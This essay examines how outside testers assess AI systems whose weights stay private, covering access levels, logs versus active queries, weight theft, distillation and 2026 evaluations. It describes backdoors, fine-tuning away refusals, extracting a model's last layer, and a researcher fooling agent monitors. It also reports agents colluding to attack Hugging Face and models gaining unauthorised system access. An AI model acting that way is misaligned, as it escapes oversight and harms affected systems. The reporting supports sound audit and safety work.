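# Why outsiders rarely get the weights of deployed AI systems, and what logs of behaviour can and cannot show

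## What can an outside tester see, and who chooses the inputs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on neural networks, which combine many simple calculations and acquire their behaviour through training on data. The companies that build the most capable systems usually sell access to them but keep the networks private, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because they fear theft and misuse. An outside tester, meaning anyone who assesses a system without working for its developer (such as an auditor, regulator, researcher or customer), therefore has to judge its safety largely from its behaviour. The tester can read records of what the system has already done, or give it new inputs and observe how it responds. These two methods support very different conclusions, even when the tester sees equally little of the system's inner workings.

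### Weights, activations and the product around them

A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight that stays the same for every input, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, the weights 0.5 and −1, and a function that turns any negative total into zero. The inputs 8 and 1 give 4 − 1 = 3, so the neuron passes on 3. The inputs 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 = −2, so it passes on 0. These outputs are activations, the intermediate values that a network computes afresh for each input.

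Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as an algorithm that adjusts the strength of connections when the network makes mistakes. A large model has many billions of weights, and nobody can tell how it will behave just by reading them. But anyone who has the weights can run the network on any input and observe every activation.

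An AI product consists of more than weights. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37 for their definitions, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the definitions in those documents were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about the border between "model" and "system". They propose that a model is the trained numbers plus the architecture, which specifies how to apply them, and that a system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that joins the parts. In this sense, ChatGPT is a system and GPT-5 is one of the models that have powered it. In their analysis of a typical chatbot, the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company places ahead of the user's message, influences every answer but belongs only to the system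 because it contains no trained numbers. A database that the product searches for facts also belongs only to the system. Filters on inputs and outputs are harder to classify, since a filter may be a list of rules or a small trained network with its own weights.

The same weights can behave differently in two products, or in one product on two days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case configuration drift. A company leaves the model untouched but switches on a new tool, relaxes a filter, or routes some users' requests to another model at certain hours, and earlier test results no longer describe what people use. The distinction between model and product has also come up in court. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, over obscene material that the app produced. According to Sun and colleagues,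 the court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model, because the parts added around the model had led it to produce the material.

A model's weights and the software around it often change together. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it also updated the harness of its coding agent Codex, the software through which the model operates a computer. OpenAI reported that the two changes together made tasks finish 1.9 times as fast. A customer timing tasks could not have told how much of that gain came from the new weights and how much from the new harness.

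Safety testers face the same difficulty with higher stakes. Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison. The model may have refused, or a filter may have caught the question before it reached the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the filter separately from the rest of the system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards in the released product can hide what the model can do. If the refusal came only from the filter, a thief who ran the stolen weights without it would not be refused.

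### How far in a tester can see

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to give a chatbot a thousand exam questions and mark the answers, or to try phrasings that might get around its safeguards.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would have to ask about 10,000 times on average to see one "yes", while a grey-box tester can read the probability, 0.0001, from a single run.

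White-box access gives a tester the weights, activations and gradients in full. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a number in the input or the network changed slightly. In the small neuron above, with inputs of 8 and 1, raising the first input by 1 raises the output by 0.5, while raising the second by 1 lowers the output by 1. A tester looking for an input that breaks a safeguard can use gradients to work towards one step by step, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error.

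Casper and colleagues also introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about the system, including its training data, code, documents and the developer's internal test results. A tester with the training data can check whether it contained the thousand exam questions. If it did, a high mark may show only that the model had memorised the answers.

Researchers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently, so a reader who learns that an audit was "grey-box" still needs to know exactly what the auditors could access. One common test is fine-tuning, a short round of further training, which can show whether a dangerous ability that earlier training suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box when the tester supplies only the data, and as white-box when the tester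 also sets the mathematical objective. Researchers also disagree about the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. Charnock and colleagues allow it within black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box, which fits better if "black-box" means only inputs and outputs.

### Logs and queries

Who chose the inputs is a separate question from what the tester can see. A log is a stored record of the inputs a system received in use and what it did with them, and a trace is the record of one run. Passive analysis means drawing conclusions from logs whose inputs the tester did not choose. An active query is an input, or a whole situation, that the tester designs and gives to the system to see how it responds. A researcher who reads transcripts of a developer's own safety tests is also doing passive analysis, even though someone chose the inputs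 carefully, because the researcher cannot add to them.

*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a robot that delivers crates and has so far encountered only blue ones. A person or program working out the robot's rules from the record might list whatever was true on every successful run: the crate was within reach, the path was clear, and the crate was blue. The learner may then conclude that a crate has to be blue. Most people would dismiss colour at once, but they would be relying on what they know about robots in general, since nothing in the log supports them. They could also be wrong, because a robot whose camera finds crates by their colour would leave exactly the same record.

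A longer record of blue deliveries does not help an observer tell whether the robot delivers any crate or only blue ones. Under both hypotheses, the probability that it delivers a blue crate is 1. The probability of n blue deliveries is therefore 1ⁿ under both, and the ratio between them is 1, whether n is ten or ten million. An observer who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely has no reason to change their mind. A red crate would distinguish the hypotheses, because the probability that the robot delivers it is 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

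So the tester puts down a red crate that matches the last blue one in size and weight, in the same spot. If the robot delivers it, the blue-only rule is false. If the robot leaves it, colour makes a difference, because nothing else has changed. One trial is enough because Verma and Srivastava assume a deterministic robot, one that always does the same thing in the same situation. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so a tester would have to repeat the query many times and compare how often each answer appears. The red-crate trial doesn't show what the robot would do with a very heavy crate.

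A passive learner can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real condition. Verma and Srivastava imagine a truck that has only ever driven within one city. Nobody can tell from its traces whether the start and destination must be in the same city, because no trace includes a trip between cities.

An active tester can place a red crate, while someone who only reads the log has to rely on one appearing by chance. If one does appear, the reader could learn what the tester learned, provided the red crates did not also differ in some other way, such as arriving only on the night shift.

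What a tester can see and who chooses the inputs vary independently:

| | Tester reads logs (passive) | Tester chooses the inputs (active) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs and outputs only** | Read the record of blue-crate deliveries. With the log alone, this is less than black-box access. | Put down a red crate and see whether the robot delivers it. This is black-box access in full use. |
| **Some internals as well** | Read stored activations from the blue-crate runs. | Put down a red crate and read the activations while the robot handles it. |

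Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. A tester with this access may still work passively, by studying what ordinary users sent. Someone who holds only the log cannot submit anything, and so has less than black-box access, even with millions of traces. A company can grant access to logs or to an interface for querying the model without granting both, and Brundage and colleagues list the two separately among the things a developer might open to auditors.

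The stored activations in the lower left cell are easy to overrate. A tester can learn a good deal from them about what happened inside the network on past runs, but all of those runs involved blue crates. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on a picture of a red crate.

### Safety questions about inputs that have not yet occurred

For some safety questions, the log is better evidence than an outside test. How often a medical chatbot misinforms its current users depends on what those users have asked. The log records their questions, and a tester's invented ones may not resemble them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system turns out to be in the world.

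Other questions concern inputs that nobody has sent. For example, a model that has not been released has no log of public use. Charnock and colleagues note that testers without access before release cannot detect dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, in time to inform the decision to release. If testers had to wait for the log, the first evidence that a model can guide someone through an attack might be a record of it doing so.

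Misuse after release raises the same problem, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that the safeguards miss. A month of ordinary conversations shows a tester what ordinary users do, but very little about what a determined attacker could get the system to do. Changes to the product create another gap. When a company first lets an agent delete files or make payments, the existing logs only show how it behaved without those abilities.

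Backdoors are harder still to find, even when the tester chooses the inputs. A backdoor is a behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Until the trigger appears, the system's log can look just like that of a system without a backdoor. An active tester can send the trigger but first has to think of it, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. The red crate test worked because the tester had thought to vary colour. A robot that drops any crate whose serial number ends in 777 would pass that test, and probably most others that a tester would think to run.

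## Why do developers keep the weights from outsiders?

An outsider who worries about backdoors has good reason to ask for the weights, but the developers of the most capable models mostly refuse. How strong the developers' reasons are depends on whether the outsider wants publication or supervised inspection. Publishing the weights lets anyone download a copy and do as they like with it. Under supervised inspection, a named tester runs computations on the weights while the developer keeps every copy. Casper and colleagues call the fullest form of this "de facto white-box" access, where the tester can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Some arguments that are nearly decisive against publication barely apply to inspection.

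### What a rival could learn

A rival who obtained the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could run it without paying to train it. The rival would also benefit from the developer's data and training methods without having to work out what they were. Frontier models are expensive to train and cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At half a cent, $78 million would buy 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words.

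A rival who obtains the weights also needs the architecture to run them. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees have to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. OpenAI left the architecture, model size, hardware and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety.

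Some of this information can leak through an ordinary customer interface. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of a language model's calculation, which turns a list of internal numbers into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

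A toy model shows why the difference matters. Suppose it has a single internal number, x, and a vocabulary of three words, with last-layer weights of 2, −1 and 3. The words' scores are then 2x, −x and 3x, so their ratio is 2 : −1 : 3 whatever the question. After seeing the scores for a few questions, an outsider can tell that only one internal number varies, and the ratio reveals most of the information in the last layer. The outsider still can't tell whether the weights are 2, −1 and 3 or 4, −2 and 6, because doubling the weights and halving x leaves every score the same.

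The same principle applies with 4,096 internal numbers. Once an outsider has collected slightly more than 4,096 sets of scores, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets at which this begins is the network's width, which tends to increase with its total size.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that displayed the full list of scores, so they reconstructed it from the probabilities and settings that some interfaces offered. For less than $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from ambiguities like the one in the toy model. For less than $200, they found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, and the researchers deleted what they had extracted. OpenAI and Google then changed their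 interfaces to make the attack harder.

One layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues note that known methods for copying whole networks through queries do not scale to production language models. The finding matters mainly for what a company should show anonymous customers. Output probabilities are useful to safety testers, as the example of the one-in-10,000 "yes" showed, but they also made it possible to work out the model's width.

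Competition is therefore a strong reason not to publish the weights of a model that a company sells. It is a weaker reason to refuse supervised inspection, because an inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement and leaves without a copy cannot run a rival service. But inspectors remember what they have seen, and Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

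### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so it does not require the other model's weights. A developer might put a million programming questions to a stronger model, store the answers, and train a smaller model to produce them. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015. She added that many researchers use major companies' models this way, and that people in the field largely regard it as legitimate so long as the result does not compete commercially with the original.

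Commercial distillation has become a diplomatic dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Fortune, 2026). On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies called distillation a core part of several of these companies' strategies. They said the companies sent requests through cloud platforms and resellers to hide their origin, and used techniques to extract the American models' normally hidden reasoning.

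Anthropic attributed a further 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the peak as nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 a day per account if the traffic was evenly spread. These counts come from Anthropic, which considers itself the victim. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American claims as groundless and defended distillation as common practice among AI companies everywhere, including in the United States, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Since both sides accept that distillation is a normal technique, much of the argument is about whether these companies broke the terms of service and whether doing so is theft.

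Keeping the weights private makes copying slower and less exact, though it does not stop distillation. Someone who steals the weights has the same model. A distiller has to pay for or disguise millions of queries, and the resulting model has learned the answers to those queries but may differ from the original elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in April that distillation campaigns let foreign firms release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

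Defences against distillation can get in the way of outside testers who have no arrangement with the developer. The three agencies advised companies to look out for unusually heavy use and, when they suspect distillation, to alter their models' answers subtly to make them less useful as training data. A researcher who sends 50,000 automated questions to measure a failure rate could easily raise the same suspicion. If the company then altered the answers, the researcher would be measuring behaviour that ordinary customers never see, possibly without knowing it. A developer that knows who the tester is can avoid this problem, since it can expect the traffic and inspect every query. The risk of distillation is a reason to hide a model's reasoning from the public and limit bulk queries, but it's a poor reason to refuse a supervised inspector.

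### Theft

A company cannot disable a stolen file of weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. RAND's report counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The cases were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both seem to have leaked through outsiders who had legitimate copies. Meta had been distributing LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

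These leaks show why security staff dislike giving another organisation a copy of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1% chance of losing its copy in any year, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance that at least one copy is lost in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With fifty, it is about 39%. Sending the weights to every university group that wants to test them would therefore be risky even if each group were careful. An inspector who works on the developer's own machines adds much less risk, but an attacker could still try to get in through the inspector's account or laptop.

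RAND's (2024) summary of the same study listed 38 ways of attacking weights, from simply deceiving employees to seizing the weights by military force. RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80% chance. It advised companies to gather all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. It also advised them to hire outside specialists to attack their defences, so good security does not require excluding every outsider.

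The size of the weights file makes it harder to steal. A 2-terabyte model would take about eighteen and a half days to copy out through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, which gives the company time to notice. RAND also observed that most uses of a model do not require reading out the full weights. A company can therefore place them behind an interface that runs the model and returns results but does not release the file. Supervised inspection can use the same arrangement.

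RAND grades the protection of model weights on five levels. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for the third level, which is meant to withstand organised crime and disloyal insiders, and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to twelve months. The fifth level is meant to withstand the most capable states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the assessments, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level. Reuters could not confirm the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

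In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The Israeli news site ynet reported that an Anthropic spokesperson said in December that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for computers used in development. OpenAI said that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

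The threat of theft is plausible enough to justify the caution. Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting proprietary models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Developers' own defences are not excellent, but even if they were, theft would be a strong reason not to hand out copies.

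Better security may also make inspection harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for the fifth security level with limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical entry. A visiting tester, however, would normally want to install new tools and try something different each day. Such a data center would need to include testing facilities from the start, because adding them later would mean loosening these restrictions.

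### Misuse by whoever holds a copy

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters that surround a commercial chatbot. They can also remove the refusals that training put into the weights, though this takes a little more work. They collect requests that the model declines, write the answers they want, and compute gradients that show how to change each weight to make those answers more probable. After enough small changes, the model complies. Safety testers use the same method, called fine-tuning, for their own purposes.

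Developers also cannot see what outsiders do with their own copy of a model. RAND wrote in 2024 that once attackers have the weights, abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". The only other things they need are the architecture and enough computing power to run it. Developers of hosted models can watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and work on biological and conventional weapons. Anthropic could disrupt them because the requests passed through its own servers, and it would have seen nothing if the same people had run a copy on their own computers.

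Losing control of the weights is a stronger reason not to publish them when the model can do more harm. The loss hardly matters if the model adds little to what a search engine offers, but it matters a great deal if the model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems unaided, and that risk would last for as long as anyone kept the file.

Supervised inspectors never hold a copy of the weights, but they often want a version of the model that does not refuse, so that they can measure what it is capable of. Access to that version is almost as sensitive. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use it to get help with a cyberattack. They add that a tester who studies the filters closely learns how to defeat them, and this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked.

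Harm can also occur when nobody intends any. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for evaluation, and reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. No weights leaked. The incidents show that outside testing needs its own security, which bears on how to run an inspection and who should run it.

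### Other people's information

Weights can contain traces of the text that a model learned from. Suppose a doctor's seven-digit telephone number appeared on many web pages in the training data. A model trained without those pages would give that number a probability of about one in ten million. A model that gives it a probability of 0.9 after the words "you can call the doctor on" has almost certainly memorised it. With the weights, a tester can run this check on any name and number. The same check works on a page of a novel, so it would also interest a copyright holder's lawyers.

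Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list privacy and trade secrets as the main grounds on which companies resist giving auditors access. They also note that people have extracted training data through ordinary query interfaces, so withholding the weights only partly protects people whose details are in that data.

Contracts can also restrict what developers share. RAND observed that developers buy some of their training data from commercial suppliers, and a supplier may well forbid the buyer to pass it on. A business that pays for a customised model may have supplied confidential records for the training and expect nobody else to see them. These duties apply most strongly to the training data itself.

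There is less public evidence on this point than on theft. It shows that models can reveal memorised text, but gives little indication of how often privacy or a contract actually prevented an inspection. Either would be a sound reason not to publish weights that hold personal information, because the developer cannot later delete one person's details from thousands of copies. Giving an inspector access is easier. Hospitals and banks already let outside auditors see confidential records under a duty of secrecy, and a tester looking for hidden triggers may not need to see the training data.

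### The cost of hosting a tester

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A tester would need 25 specialised AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it, and more to run it at a useful speed. Few universities or regulators have that much hardware to spare. The software that spreads the work across the chips is often the developer's own, written to serve customers quickly. It may have no function for saving activations or changing them partway through a run, in which case an engineer, usually one with other work to do, has to add one.

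Charnock and colleagues treat staff time and security as the two main obstacles to deeper access. Setting up safeguards for an inspection takes experienced people, and a company may not have enough of them. Longer evaluations can also delay a release. The researchers suggest that companies appoint one person to handle the evaluators and adopt standard terms, so that nobody has to negotiate every visit from scratch.

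These costs are a stronger objection to inspection than to publication. When a developer posts its weights online, whoever downloads them pays for the hardware, but a developer that hosts a tester has to supply the machines and the staff. That is a real expense for a small company, but a much less convincing objection from one that spends billions of dollars on computing, since a tester would use a tiny share of its machines for a few weeks.

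### What a tester might find

An inspection can also uncover problems that hurt the company. A tester may discover that a model gives dangerous medical advice, or that a safeguard the company advertised does not work. If the finding becomes public, customers may leave. If someone later comes to harm and sues, a written report is evidence that the company had been warned. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks developers face when they grant deeper access.

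Most of the other objections weaken as the conditions of inspection improve. A tester who works on site and leaves without a copy poses little threat to trade secrets, and better isolation reduces the risk of theft. But the risk of embarrassment grows, because more skilled testers with fuller access can find more problems. A company that worried mainly about bad findings would therefore have the most to lose from the inspections that raise the fewest other concerns.

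Critics suspect that this happens. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI law, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" for verifying an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. They also point out that a developer who knows about a black-box test can adjust the model's answers to that test without fixing the underlying fault.

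Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest that exists even when everyone acts in good faith. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release work for a company that gains from releasing it soon, and safety teams may come under pressure to narrow their questions or approve a model early. They accept that many details are legitimately confidential, but note that companies already share secrets, under controlled terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. An AI company that opens its accounts to an auditor every year cannot easily argue that confidentiality rules out all inspection.

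Developers say they share sensitive material with chosen outsiders and withhold from the public only what would do harm. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it had redacted text that would have directly increased the risk of misuse, or revealed commercially sensitive information without a matching benefit to the public. It gave the full text to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, went further and supported giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems. Developers can also argue that inspection is in their interest. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies win cautious customers and show in court that they took reasonable care.

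Asking METR about the redactions was good practice, because it let an outsider check whether the stated reasons matched what was removed. Other arrangements offer less protection. When outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the Hugging Face platform in 2026, OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, according to Goyal and colleagues. That rule covers embarrassing findings as well as trade secrets, and readers of the published report can't tell whether OpenAI used it to hide anything.

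The critics' suspicion is easiest to test when a company has named a specific harm. If the concern is theft, the company can let a tester work on site, using a monitored computer that can't copy the weights. If it agrees to this, that is good evidence that theft was the real concern. If it still refuses, either the cost is too high or it has some other reason, and outsiders are entitled to ask which.

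### Organisations that rent a model

A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans usually doesn't have the model's weights. It pays to send images to a model on the supplier's computers, and the supplier has the same reasons to keep the weights from the hospital as from a rival. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020) observed in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* that users increasingly lack access to a model's workings, training method and training data for "legal, economic, competitive" reasons. They noted that this is a particular problem when a model is used in a different setting from the one it was trained in. For example, a model may have been trained on scans of younger patients from a different machine, and the hospital could then infer little from its advertised accuracy about how well it will perform there.

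The hospital can still test the model on its own scans, but specialists must establish the correct diagnosis for each one, which is slow and expensive. The hospital can also describe everything it added to the product, such as its instructions to the model and the rules for when a doctor must check the result. Similarly, a bank can give its regulator a complete account of how it uses a rented model to screen loan applications, but it cannot explain why the model scored one applicant below another. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They add that organisations that adopt AI now, while legal standards are unsettled, risk being found negligent by a court later.

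The problem is hardest for public agencies, because people often have a right to challenge their decisions. The best-known court case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned much simpler software. Eric Loomis appealed to the Wisconsin Supreme Court after his sentencing judge considered a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe, treated how it weighed different factors as a trade secret. Loomis could check the answers about himself that the program used, but neither he nor the court could examine how it turned them into a score. He argued that this violated his right to due process.

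The court ruled against him. It let judges keep considering the scores as long as a score did not determine the sentence, and it required reports containing scores to carry written warnings. One warning must state that the company's claim of secrecy prevents disclosure of how the program calculates its scores. It is useful for the judge to know that this information is missing, but nobody in the courtroom can provide it. A state agency could have avoided this problem by making inspection a condition of the purchase. It has much less bargaining power once it has signed a contract and depends on the tool.

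### Models with public weights

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Examples from the last months of 2026 are Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo. Customers like such models because they can adapt them, run them on their own computers and often pay less. Most of the arguments for secrecy no longer apply to these models. As RAND observed, there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that everyone can download. The risk of misuse remains, and the developer can do little about it after release.

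Public weights let anyone with the hardware do white-box testing, but they don't ensure that anyone has done it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights, and reviews how 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 had been evaluated. Only one family satisfied all four approaches, and most satisfied none. According to the paper, much of existing evaluation practice was designed for models that stay on the developer's servers.

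The weights also don't show what a particular organisation has done with them. Suppose a bank announces that its customer assistant runs on a well-known open-weight model. A tester downloads the model, studies it for a month and finds that it never recommends a specific investment. The bank's assistant may still do so. The bank may have fine-tuned its copy on years of sales calls, or compressed the weights to save memory, which can change some answers. It has almost certainly written a system prompt and connected the model to customer accounts, and it may send difficult questions to a different model. None of this is in the file the tester downloaded. Published weights also usually come without the training data, so the tester can't check whether the model was trained on investment advice.

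The tester can ask the bank's assistant and the downloaded model the same questions and compare the answers. If only the assistant recommends a fund, the bank has changed something that affects the recommendation. Either a system prompt written to promote sales or fine-tuning could have this effect, and the comparison cannot show which. To find out, the tester would need to see the bank's configuration or run the bank's copy of the weights without the prompt.

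## What access do outsiders get instead, and how much do they miss?

In 2026 several developers that keep their weights private let outside testers work with internal models, documents and staff. These testers read much that customers never see, especially the models' unedited reasoning. As far as the published terms show, few of them could examine weights or activations. How much they missed depends on what they were trying to find out, and experiments have begun to measure the loss for different kinds of questions.

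### Inside the companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it robust enough to survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

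The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's list of what they provided doesn't include weights or activations, but information about the models' design partly made up for this. An agent that could plan at length without writing anything down would be hard to monitor. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many steps before it produces the next token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites information about architecture to show that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning silently. Test questions alone could not have established this, because a model that always wrote out its reasoning in tests might still have been able to reason without doing so.

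The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers influenced these terms, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment.

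One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. This active test of the system around the model required access to Anthropic's internal software, but not to the weights.

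The next major inquiry allowed far less active testing. In July 2026 OpenAI gave many agents a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what OpenAI let them see afterwards. The three researchers had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back for two more two-day visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

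The outside researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited most of the investigation to passive analysis. The outside researchers could work out what the agents had done and what they had written while doing it. The seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and nobody could have tested that without the model. According to The Decoder, METR wants a fuller kind of investigation, in which investigators can run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier incidents.

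The researchers also had more material than they could read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the incident, and the researchers could not rule out that the agents had misled them about what the transcripts contained.

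OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but the statement is better than none.

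### Employee-like access

METR had already reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports by reading documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This outside-the-box access is useful for checking an argument, but a reviewer sees only the documents the company hands over.

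In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the aim as narrowing the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

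Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak the architecture, but according to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when a question depends on them. This exception could matter because METR's earlier conclusion about silent reasoning relied on architectural information. Neither Reuters nor Clubic says whether METR receives weights or activations.

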